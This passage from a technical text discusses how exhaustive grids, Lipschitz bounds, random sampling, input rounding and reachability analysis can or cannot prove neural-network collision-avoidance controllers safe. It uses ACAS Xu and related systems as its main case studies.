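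Whether even that is enough depends on *L*, and simple geometry gives a rough lower limit for it. Suppose the aircraft start 60,760 feet apart on nearly a collision course. If neither turns, changing the bearing by one degree changes the miss distance by about 1,060 feet, a slope of 382,000 feet per full 360 degrees. The controller does not remove this sensitivity, because it does not intervene when the aircraft will pass at a comfortable distance.

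The 10-cell grid therefore has a slack *L*δ of at least 19,000 feet, and the 100-cell grid at least 1,900. If the closest tested encounter was 1,500 feet and the limit is 500, the margin is 1,000 feet. Both grids have more slack than that, so neither can prove that untested encounters stay outside the limit. Bringing the slack below 1,000 feet would take at least 191 cells per axis, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ scenarios and 80 years of computing. These figures exclude encounters that start too close for any controller to resolve. Using finer cells for the sensitive variables and coarser ones for the rest would reduce the number of scenarios, but not how fast it grows with *n*.

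If the intruder's turn rate can change every second for a minute, each second's rate is another variable, and *n* rises from 5 to 65.

| Scenario space | Variables | 2 cells per axis | 10 cells per axis | 100 cells per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder flies straight | 5 | 32 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Intruder picks three turn rates, 20 seconds each | 8 | 256 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Intruder picks a turn rate every second | 65 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁶⁵ | 10¹³⁰ |
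| Forest of 50 trees, two coordinates each | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |

Even with only two cells per axis, the grid for the one-minute intruder would take 12 billion years to run. Restricting the intruder to left, straight or right doesn't help much, because that still leaves 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, sequences for every starting position. Letting it turn only three times makes the grid feasible, but the claim then covers only intruders that turn three times, at 20-second intervals. The number of bins grows in the same way when an operating domain is divided into them.

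Collision-avoidance tables can account for an intruder's maneuvers without listing every sequence of them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes a vertical system with 65 relative altitudes, 39 climb rates for each aircraft, 41 time values and nine previous advisories, which makes over 36 million states. The intruder can change its climb rate every second, yet the table contains no 40-second sequences, because dynamic programming uses only the present state and the next. A test grid of whole flights cannot use this shortcut, because it treats each flight as a single result.

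### Placing the points better

Low-discrepancy sequences, such as those of Sobol and Halton, spread points evenly without lining them up, but the number of tests needed still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, each of *N* tests covers a cube with sides of at most 2δ. Together the cubes must fill the whole space, so *N* is at least (1/(2δ))ⁿ. The regular grid achieves exactly this number, so no arrangement of the same number of points has lower dispersion.

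These sequences do have practical advantages. The tester can stop after any number of runs, and each variable takes many different values instead of the ten in the 10⁵-point grid. If only two of the five variables affect separation, the points cover those two far more densely than the grid does.

Random points cover a space less efficiently than a grid. *A Variance-Based Analysis of Sample Complexity for Grid Coverage* (2025) studies how many random points it takes to hit every cell of a grid whose cell size depends on *L*. For 10⁵ cells, 1.45 million are enough with 95% confidence, about 14 times as many as a grid with one point per cell. Random points may also lie in the corners of their cells, so the guaranteed dispersion is a full cell width instead of half. *ModelGuard* (2021), a tool for checking models at run time, still uses random samples and a probabilistic bound because the uniform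 grid becomes too large.

Adaptive refinement can save much more, provided *L* is known. The tester starts with large cells and runs the scenario at the centre of each. If the margin there exceeds *L* times the distance to the edge of the cell, the whole cell is safe and needs no more tests. Otherwise the tester splits the cell and tests the smaller ones in the same way, until every cell is safe or a run fails. With five variables, a margin ten times as large allows cells ten times as wide, so 100,000 times fewer cells cover the same volume. If 99% of the space has such margins, the 80 years of computing shrink to about ten months.

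Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, worked out the best possible saving. They count the runs needed to find the worst loss and certify it to within a tolerance η. The number is roughly proportional to

∫ d*s* / (gap(*s*) + η)ⁿ over the whole space,

where gap(*s*) is the distance by which the loss in scenario *s* stays below the worst. Scenarios far from the worst add little, as long as the gaps are large. If every scenario had the same separation, one run would find the worst case, but certifying it would take a full grid of about (*L*/η)ⁿ runs to exclude a hidden bump somewhere between the points. So a controller that produces much the same separation everywhere is the hardest kind to certify this precisely, although a wide margin over the safety limit still helps with the simpler question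 of whether anything fails.

### Why the separation can jump

All of this assumes that *L* exists, but in collision avoidance it often doesn't. An advisory system issues whichever advisory has the best score, once a second in Julian and Kochenderfer's designs. The network's scores vary continuously with the state, but where left and right are nearly tied, an inch's difference in starting position can decide which way the ownship turns. At 200 feet per second, a strong turn lasting 20 seconds moves it about 1,900 feet to one side. Two flights that began an inch apart and turned opposite ways are then about 3,800 feet apart, and one may pass much closer to the intruder.

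Angles add another kind of jump. Relative headings of −π and π are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and the network need not score them the same. Cutting the scenario space at that heading solves the problem for the starting position, but not when the heading crosses the cut in mid-flight, because two neighbouring flights may cross it at different moments and receive different advisories.

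Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a controller can sometimes be safe only if its action changes abruptly as its state changes. Suppose a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of a road passes it on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. If its steering depends continuously on its state, some start in between leads into the obstacle. They simulated starts at the centre of the road and 0.01 metres to either side. A policy that could switch abruptly avoided the obstacle, while a continuous one broke the safety limit. The failing starts filled a band less than a centimetre wide, and Zou and colleagues think earlier studies missed the problem because random starts seldom land there.

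The same thing happened with a real mobile robot moving at 0.3 metres per second. Under the continuous policy, the robot got around a box when it started to one side but hit the box when it started in the centre. Neither experiment involved a drone, which might fly over a low box. But a drone would face the same choice between left and right at a tree trunk that reaches above its permitted altitude.

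The quadrotor policies that turn depth images into thrust are usually continuous functions, so they may well have a finite *L*, but a very large one near such a band. Suppose the band is 1 centimetre wide and the starting line is 4 metres long. A grid of 100 starts, 4 centimetres apart, has a 75% chance of missing the band if its alignment is arbitrary. If it misses, rerunning the same grid will miss again. A set of 1,200 random starts has a 95% chance of hitting the band at least once.

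Jumps are harmless if the tester knows where they are, because the tester can then divide the space along them and apply the bound to each piece separately, using only the tests inside that piece. But in a one-minute encounter with five possible advisories each second, there may be up to 5⁶⁰ advisory sequences, each with its own piece of the space. Many never occur, but finding out which ones do is a large part of the verification problem.

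A finite *L* is useful because it means a failure must be surrounded by scenarios with small margins. If the separation in one scenario is exactly at the limit, every scenario within a distance *m*/*L* has a margin of at most *m*, and a fine enough grid must include one of them. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a similar result for simulation models. Two models with Lipschitz constants of at most *L* cannot differ greatly at one point without also differing in a ball around it. A sudden stop, such as a cart hitting a wall, has no finite constant, so the ball can be arbitrarily small. In the paper's experiments, models that omitted the wall could pass a test on random runs, and a planner that relied on such a model pinned the cart against the wall in every episode.

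### Estimated and proved constants

A tester can estimate *L* by dividing the difference in loss between each pair of tested scenarios by the distance between them and taking the largest result. This estimate can't exceed the true constant, but it may be far below it. For example, if the separation is 2,000 feet everywhere except in a narrow dip between the grid points, every measured slope is zero. The estimated *L* is then zero too, and the bound would wrongly rule out the dip.

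More refined estimators have the same weakness. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, notes that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every point. Samples support only a lower confidence bound, which approaches the true value as more samples are taken. The estimation rule in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) likewise reaches the true constant only in the limit and gives no upper bound from finitely many samples. According to *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), the estimate also gets harder as the number of variables grows. A tester may double the measured value to be careful, but this only adds an unproven assumption about the unsampled part of the space.

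An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can be computed from the network's weights instead. When one function feeds into another, the combination's constant is at most the product of the two functions' constants (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives a valid bound for the whole network, but usually a very loose one, because it assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as possible.

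Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, get tighter bounds from semidefinite programming, which accounts for how layers interact. The usual version's computing time rises steeply with the number of layers, so they split the problem into small ones and solve them layer by layer. The product and the tighter bound are both upper limits on the true constant. The number of cells per axis is proportional to *L*, so with five variables, halving the bound makes the grid 32 times smaller. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow very quickly with size, and *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reports that one exact method works only for tiny models. Bounds for a small region of inputs are often much tighter than bounds for all inputs, which helps adaptive refinement because each small cell can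 have its own constant.

These figures describe a single decision, but the safety claim concerns a whole flight, in which each command changes the next state and so the next command. If the difference between two states can grow by 10% per second, it can grow by a factor of 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300, in a minute. At 50% per second, the factor is about 4 × 10¹⁰. For advisory systems, a constant for the scores does not help at the points where the highest-scoring advisory changes.

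*Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) deals with this growth in a study of emergency braking by cars. The method surrounds each simulated run with a tube wide enough to contain every run from nearby starting states. It divides the starting states more finely until every tube is free of collisions or a simulation produces one. The generic tube width grows as e^(*Lt*), where *L* is now the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion, and soon becomes too large to be useful. An *L* of only 0.1 per second multiplies the initial uncertainty by about 400 in a minute. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) automatically calculates tighter widths for small parts of the state space, but the calculation requires the equations of motion.

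For simulators whose equations are unavailable, Fan and colleagues learn the width from sampled runs. They report that a few dozen runs are enough for nearly 100% correctness in typical car models. But with 36 runs and 95% confidence, the theorem behind the method still allows the learned width to be wrong for up to 8% of the starting states. A safety proof that looks deterministic can therefore rest on a probabilistic estimate of *L*.

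Distance-aware error bounds apply the same idea to a learned function. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) trains networks that output a maximum error with each prediction, and this error grows with the distance to the nearest training point. A tester could train such a network to predict the separation in untested scenarios and run the next simulation where the prediction minus the maximum error is lowest. The error bound is guaranteed only if the Lipschitz constants are known. In a simulated control task with several agents, the method reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1% but did not eliminate collisions.

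### When a coarse grid is enough

A coarse grid proves the universal claim if *L* is proved for the closed-loop separation and the smallest tested margin exceeds *L*δ. This can take few runs. Suppose a slow drone has four uncertain variables and a proof shows that its clearance changes by at most 2 metres over the full range of the space. A grid with five cells per axis takes 625 runs and makes the slack, *L*δ, 0.2 metres. If every run clears the limit by half a metre, no scenario in the space fails.

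Monotonicity can replace *L*. Samari and colleagues list it among the structural properties that reduce the need for data. Suppose a drone brakes in a straight line towards a wall. If higher speed, longer delay and stronger tailwind can each only reduce the final clearance, the true worst case is the corner of the space where all three are at their maximum, and one run there is enough. This is the best justification for a hand-picked "worst case", but it requires a proof that increasing any of the three never increases the clearance. A learned controller that starts to swerve above a certain speed may leave more clearance at the corner than at a slightly lower speed.

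Without a proved *L*, monotonicity or a similar limit, a grid with no failures proves nothing about the scenarios between its points, whether it has 10⁵ points or 10¹⁰. It doesn't support the 3/*N* limit for random tests either, because its points weren't chosen at random. Failing scenarios might fill most of the space and still miss every cell centre, although that would be a strange coincidence.

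The tester can easily fix that last problem by running one random point in each cell instead of the centre. If the cells are equally probable under the distribution *D*, the chance that all *N* runs pass is at most (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the violation probability, just as with independent draws from the whole space. So if 100,000 runs all passed, the tester would have 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 3 in 100,000. The same runs would still serve as a grid if somebody later proved a value for *L*, although the dispersion could be twice as large as with the centres.

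### Rounding the inputs

Engineers can also change the controller so that a finite set of tests covers every input its network can receive. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, add a step that rounds each input to the nearest value in a fixed list before the network sees it. For networks modelled on ACAS Xu, they used 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which gives 860,672 combinations. They ran their larger network on all of them in 0.87 seconds. Engineers can then check any rule about a single decision by searching the results.

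One of these rules requires a strong left turn for certain nearby intruders even though the previous advisory was weak right. The rule covers only 60 combinations, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a program that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check the unrounded version. The enumeration needs no Lipschitz constant, and running it on the flight computer's own software would also account for rounding errors in the arithmetic.

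The method makes the controller coarser. Headings are rounded to steps of 9 degrees, and everything within a step receives the same advisory. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because the original table gave effective advisories in earlier simulations with the same kind of rounding. The method also depends on having few inputs. For a policy with 144 lidar readings, rounding each reading to "near" or "far" would still leave 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, combinations.

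Rounding leaves a finite number of decisions to check, but the number of possible flights is still infinite because the aircraft move through continuous positions. The separation can still jump where an input crosses from one rounded value to the next, but the engineers now know exactly where those crossings are. Bak and Tran use this by rounding the states of the whole encounter instead of only the network's inputs. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) leaves the network unrounded and works out which advisories it can give anywhere inside each cell. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, this took 3.65 million cells and 32.8 million queries to a verification program, one for each of nine advisories in every cell. Each answer covers a whole cell, so the method leaves no untested points between the tests.

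## Exhaustive analysis of the ACAS Xu networks, and what random simulation missed

A neural network is made of simple arithmetic steps, so a program can prove a statement about every input in a region without running the network on each one. *Reluplex* did this for the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, but only for single decisions. In 2022, Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters over the system's full range of speeds and angles, and found collisions. They also ran 300 million random simulations of the same kind of encounter, so their results show what sampling missed in this case.

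### Proofs about a single decision

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden ReLU neurons. If we know which ones output zero, the network becomes a linear function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can then check whether any input in a region produces a forbidden output. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* extends the simplex method to leave neurons undecided and split the problem in two only when necessary. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this made it possible to verify networks ten times larger than before.

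The usual test has ten properties, including the rule about turning when an intruder is straight ahead. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) now allows 116 seconds per problem.

Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks because they do not guarantee safety over time. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the network's output is a right turn almost as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the ownship keeps turning right until the collision. Every command looks sensible, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way.

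A controller can also fail an open-loop check and still avoid collisions. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained networks on a prototype table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Across 45 networks, they sampled 36,375 blocks of neighbouring table states that share one advisory and checked whether the network gave that advisory throughout each block. The median network was right in 99.66% of the volume and the worst in 67%, and every network was wrong somewhere. Yet a closed-loop analysis at one pair of speeds proved that no near mid-air collision was possible. A wrong advisory does no harm if no flight ever reaches that state, or if the next advisory corrects it in time.

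### Tracing collisions backwards

Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work back to the starting positions. Their method has four steps.

First, they change the controller so that, before the network runs, it rounds the relative position to 500-foot squares, each aircraft's speed to steps of 100 feet per second and the ownship's heading to steps of 1.5 degrees. As with Jia and Rinard's rounding, all flights in the same cell then get the same advisory if their previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation also match.

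Next, they cover all the unsafe states, meaning every way in which an encounter can end in a near mid-air collision. Only relative position and heading matter, so they can place the intruder at the origin, flying due east. The ownship is then somewhere inside a circle with a radius of 500 feet, which four squares cover. There are 11 bands for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's, 240 headings, five previous advisories and two vertical cases (the aircraft are at the same altitude, or their vertical separation is running out). Multiplying these gives

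4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

In the third step, the program moves each partition, which is a continuous set of states, back by one second. With a known turn rate and constant speeds, one second of flight is a linear transformation, so the program can invert it exactly. It then runs the network on every cell that the earlier set touches, keeps only the cells where the network gives the advisory that the backward step assumed, and goes back another second.

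Each trail ends in one of two ways. If it runs out of earlier states, no flight can reach that collision by that route. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has left the system's operating range and arrived at a valid start of an encounter. When every trail from every partition runs out of earlier states, the rounded controller is safe throughout the scenario space. The method needs no Lipschitz constant, and sudden changes of advisory do not invalidate it, because the program splits the set wherever the advisory changes. It follows only the advisory sequences that the rounded controller would issue and that end in a collision, instead of all 5⁶⁰ possible sequences for a one-minute encounter.

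If a trail does reach a legitimate start, the program picks a point from that set of starting states and simulates the flight from there with the original, unrounded controller. If the flight ends in a near mid-air collision, the original networks are unsafe. If it doesn't, the program halves one of the rounding steps and repeats the analysis. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a safety proof for the rounded controller or a real collision under the original one. The practical version of the theorem assumes that the colliding starts fill at least a small ball. For an isolated colliding point, the process is sure to end only because computers store numbers with finite precision.

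The two outcomes therefore apply to different controllers. A collision counts against the original networks, while a safety proof covers only the rounded version.

### Collisions in ideal conditions

The assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance and a straight-flying intruder all favour the system. A safety proof based on them would not cover cases where they fail, but they make a counterexample stronger because sensor noise, a slow response or an erratic intruder cannot have caused it.

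Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe over its full range of speeds, but the program found collisions, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. They published four cases in detail, two from the full range and two from attempts to prove safety in narrower ranges.

| Case | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | Final separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
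| Ownship turns at once but is too slow | 140 | 1,113 | 58 seconds | 309 feet |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 61 seconds | 254 feet |
| Fast ownship, vertical separation running out | 964 | 1,198 | 75 seconds | 498.5 feet |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 seconds | under 500 feet |

In the first case, the aircraft were already nearly on a collision course, and the system failed to resolve it. Alerting at a greater distance might have helped, but would probably require retraining the networks.

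The tail chase is more worrying because the system caused the near-collision. Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. When they were 54,500 feet apart, the network commanded a weak right turn and kept the ownship turning until it was back in the intruder's path.

The fast ownship was only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit when vertical separation was lost, so a slightly smaller limit would have excluded this case. The near-collision looks avoidable, since the system kept issuing right-turn advisories during the last few seconds. In the slow-intruder case, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the bearing to the intruder wrapped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump in the network's input probably caused the failure.

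Many of the failures combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so they next limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With positions rounded to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second, the program proved the rounded controller safe, checking 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and when they refined the grid, they found the collision at 964 feet per second.

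The proved range is of little use for most drones, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, close to the speed of sound. The result still shows that the method can prove safety over a continuous range of speeds, and that a real failure lies less than 4% below the lower edge of that range.

### What 300 million random runs found

To test random simulation, Bak and Tran sampled encounters uniformly from the whole scenario space, with the same perfect sensors and straight-flying intruder. The aircraft started just outside the system's operating range, between 60,760 and 63,160 feet apart. Each batch had 1.5 million runs, the number they give for an earlier evaluation of the networks. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with the altitude difference shrinking. In the second set, they also sampled the time until vertical separation was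 lost, from 25 to 160 seconds.

| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Collision rate | 1 in 88,000 runs | 1 in 21 million runs |
| Chance that a batch finds no collision | 4 in 100 million | 93% |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding one | 263,000 | 64 million |
| Fastest ownship in a sampled collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by tracing backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

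The 93% follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur. With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, the chance of none is e⁻⁰·⁰⁷, or 0.93. That average means seven collisions over 100 batches, so at least 93 batches had none. Seven collisions give only a rough estimate of the rate, so the 95% interval for the chance of a batch without collisions runs from 87% to 97%.

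So a tester who ran 1.5 million encounters with changing altitude would most likely have reported no collisions. The zero-failure bound would then have put the violation probability below 2 in a million with 95% confidence. That would have been correct, since the actual rate was about 5 in 100 million, and the tester would have been wrong only to conclude that the system never fails.

Even 150 million runs missed the collisions with the fastest ownships. For encounters at the same altitude, no sampled collision had an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search found one at 882. By the same reasoning as for the sampled worst case, we can be 95% confident that collisions above the highest ownship speed in a sampled collision make up less than 2 in 100 million encounters under this distribution. Sampling the whole space evenly is the simplest kind of search, and a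 search that concentrated on close encounters might have found these collisions sooner.

Bak and Tran describe the sampled failures as mostly slow intruders and fast ownships, but their figures show the opposite. In the level-flight collisions, the intruder averaged 998 feet per second and the ownship 133. One of the intruder figures must also be wrong. They report a lowest speed of 927.6 feet per second and a standard deviation of 147.5, but with an average of 997.8 and a permitted maximum of 1,200, the standard deviation could not exceed about 119. The backward search found a collision with an intruder at 390 feet per second, but this error makes it less certain that random sampling missed all collisions with intruders that slow. The comparison of ownship speeds does not have this problem.

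Sheikhi and Bak repeated the random test with one million runs for each of eight settings, which they proposed as benchmarks. When they varied everything at once, with both aircraft at the same altitude and the intruder flying straight, the collision rate was 0.0008. The column heading gives the unit as per cent, but the caption gives it as collisions per million runs, which can't be right because a million runs can't produce a fraction of a collision. As a percentage, the figure means eight collisions per million runs, close enough to the 11.4 per million in the larger test that chance could explain the difference.

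They also let the intruder turn at a constant rate. This raised the rate to between 411 and 599 collisions per million, depending on the turn's direction and strength, which is 50 to 75 times as many as with a straight-flying intruder. Some of these encounters may have been impossible to resolve. Even so, assuming the intruder flies straight makes the system look much safer than it would be against aircraft that turn.

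### Proofs for unrounded networks

Researchers have also proved closed-loop safety for networks without rounding, but for much narrower sets of scenarios. Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source system of 40 networks with half as many neurons per layer as the ACAS Xu networks. It covers intruders up to 50,000 feet away, with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

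They divided the state space into 74.1 million cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory that each network could give anywhere in each cell. With 40 networks and five advisories, this took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. They then worked forwards from all the cells in which an encounter can begin, adding, second by second, every cell that the aircraft could reach under any of the possible advisories. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after vertical separation was lost, and the aircraft were at least 1,046 feet apart in every reachable cell.

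This method is conservative. If the network would turn left at even one point in a cell, the program treats a left turn as possible from anywhere in that cell. A safety proof therefore holds for the real networks, but a failed proof does not show that a collision is possible, because the path to it may exist only in the approximation. Tracing backwards avoids this problem because it can test each suspected collision on the original controller.

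The proof for HorizontalCAS required exact turns and an intruder that did not turn. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, the program could no longer rule out a collision. They retrained the networks to alert more readily. The new networks were provably safe with deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second for both aircraft, but they issued alerts more often. Initial attempts with equal speeds also failed, because small approximation errors let the intruder get gradually closer.

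Position errors of up to 5% made the analysis about 100 times slower, and again it could not prove safety. Many cells now allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the program couldn't exclude endless reversals. The vertical system, VerticalCAS, had a similar problem when the pilot responded up to three seconds late. Suppose the system orders a descent because the intruder is just above, but the pilot is still following an older order to climb. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude, the system reverses its advice, and this can repeat. Blocking a second reversal made the system provably safe despite the delay.

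At the same fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu controller safe in 60.6 seconds on their server. That is at most about two hours of processor time, a hundredth of the 227 hours for HorizontalCAS, although the ACAS Xu networks are larger. The proof took less time because its claim is weaker. It covers the rounded controller, while HorizontalCAS was proved safe as trained. The collisions at other speeds also show that a proof for one pair of speeds is little evidence of safety across the full range.

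Irfan and colleagues applied the forward method to ACAS sXu, with the ownship at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse to give a conclusive result. With 34.6 million cells, they proved a separation of at least 1,000 feet when vertical separation was lost. If turn rates could deviate by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees it was 475 feet, below the 500-foot limit, so the proof failed. The corresponding guarantees for the original table were lower, at 781, 410 and 280 feet. Because these figures are lower bounds and may be loose by different amounts, they don't show that the table performs worse, but they do suggest that compressing it into networks need not make it harder to verify.

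In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed five of the original ACAS Xu networks in ten encounters at constant altitude. In each encounter, the speeds and headings were fixed, but the ownship could start anywhere in a 10,000-by-400-foot rectangle. Two programs, nnenum and NNV, proved all ten encounters safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours.

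In the time nnenum needs for one encounter, the same computer could run about 520,000 simulations. If all of them passed, they would establish with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 6 in a million, while the proof rules out any failure within the model. But the proof covers only that rectangle, and because speeds and headings are fixed, the ten encounters together have zero volume in the full scenario space. They include a safe tail chase with the ownship at 463 feet per second and the intruder at 900, but in the tail chase that ended in a near-collision, the ownship flew at 114 and the intruder at 1,100.

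The two programs sometimes calculated different flight paths for the ownship. In 1,000 random simulations of the safe tail chase, its sideways position differed between them by 243 feet on average and by up to 1,100 feet. Slightly different arithmetic can change an advisory near a decision boundary, and the paths then separate. The margins were wide enough that both programs gave the same verdict, but they might give different verdicts on an encounter that ends 1.5 feet inside the limit.

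### Adding chance and sensor error

A reachability proof treats a collision that needs an extremely unlikely series of accelerations the same as one that could happen every day. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision. It uses networks from VerticalCAS and assigns probabilities to the motion of both aircraft. In its model, the intruder accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all with equal probability. The ownship responds one second late and, after an advisory to manoeuvre, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

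The calculation divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the collision, much like the dynamic programming that produced the original tables. For a cell *c*, the limit is

*P*(*c*) = max over *a* of Σ *pᵢ* × max over *c*′ in *Cᵢ* of *P*(*c*′).

Here *a* runs over every advisory the network could give somewhere in the cell, *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th combination of accelerations, and *Cᵢ* is the set of cells that combination could lead to. *P* is 1 for any cell that overlaps the collision zone. Both maxima take the worst case, so the result can be too high but never too low for this model.

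The limit is useless when the cells are large. For example, in a simplified version where the intruder descends at 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave a limit of 100%. Splitting the cells where the probability varied most lowered the limit to 37% with 2.3 million cells and to 2.7% with 12 million. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells.

For the full system, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. From any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the collision probability is at most 6.05%, or at most 4.73% if both aircraft are in level flight. These figures are high partly because they apply to the worst starting state and include the wrong-way responses. About 50 random runs without a collision could support a 6% limit for one starting state, whereas the calculation covers every starting state. It therefore needs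 no distribution of encounters, but it still depends on the assumed probabilities of the accelerations.

Programs that verify single decisions can also measure how much sensor error would turn a safe encounter into a collision. The search works backwards from a near-collision. At each step, it finds the smallest input error that would make the network give each of the five advisories, and it always extends the path that has needed the least error so far. The first path to reach a safe starting point therefore needs the least error of any path into that collision.

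For the ACAS Xu networks at fixed speeds, the smallest input error found to cause a collision was 0.63% of each input's range, or about 380 feet in distance and 2.3 degrees in each angle. When only the bearing was wrong, the error had to be about 5 degrees. Most of the paths needed errors in more than three-quarters of their steps, so a single bad reading would not have been enough. The guarantee applies to one final state at a time, and researchers only sampled final states, so the true overall minimum may be lower. At other speeds, Bak and Tran found collisions that required no input error.

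### The tools in 2026 and their limits

Much of the work on ACAS Xu still concerns single decisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used the same 186 problems and time limit as the 2026 competition. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network wrongly gives clear of conflict for random inputs, again one decision at a time. The paper compares its method with a more conventional one, which ran out of time on every ACAS Xu problem.

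The annual ARCH workshop has a separate competition for closed-loop systems with neural networks. Five tools took part in 2025 and four in 2026, with 12 benchmark problems each year. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak considered such tools unable to solve the full ACAS Xu problem with unrounded networks. They noted that rounding makes the analysis more manageable but may not work for controllers with more inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which combines networks with lookup tables, still uses HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS as its test cases and cites the 2019 proofs for their closed-loop safety.

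Solvers of the same general kind as *Reluplex* can also search over environments. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues model a single drone's mission as a series of steps in a bounded three-dimensional space, with a draining battery, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. The solver searches for any permitted arrangement of the obstacles and zones in which the mission fails, and if it finds one, it returns the arrangement and the drone's path. If it proves that none exists, the mission succeeds in every environment within the stated limits, including those a test plan would have left out. But the model moves the drone from step to step by simple rules and does not include a neural network controller or wind, so a real drone that swings wide in a turn could still hit an obstacle that the model's drone avoids.

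The number of inputs remains the main obstacle for learned controllers. Katz and colleagues decide how to split a cell by running the network at its corners. A cell has 16 corners with four inputs, and each further input doubles that number, so this approach is infeasible for a lidar policy with 157 inputs. They mention other ways to choose the split, but expect their method to scale poorly to inputs such as images.

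Realistic flight dynamics also make exhaustive analysis harder. Bak and Tran can trace an encounter backwards without approximation because their model treats each second of flight as a linear transformation. Sheikhi and Bak provide a benchmark based on the F-16 fighter, in which 16 variables and nonlinear equations describe each aircraft. A program would have to approximate those equations, and the errors would accumulate from one second to the next. Wind or a manoeuvring intruder would add new possibilities at every step. Researchers who tried to verify a neural controller for tiny gliding drones modelled on a winged seed found that the complexity of the flight dynamics limited how far their reachability analysis could go.

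If engineers flew the rounded controller, the proof would apply to the controller on board. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, since the rounded controller behaves like a large lookup table and the analysis works for a network of any size or type. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly. The proof would still assume perfect sensors and rely on the other assumptions about flight. An error in the measured position can make the controller use the wrong cell, which may change the advisory.

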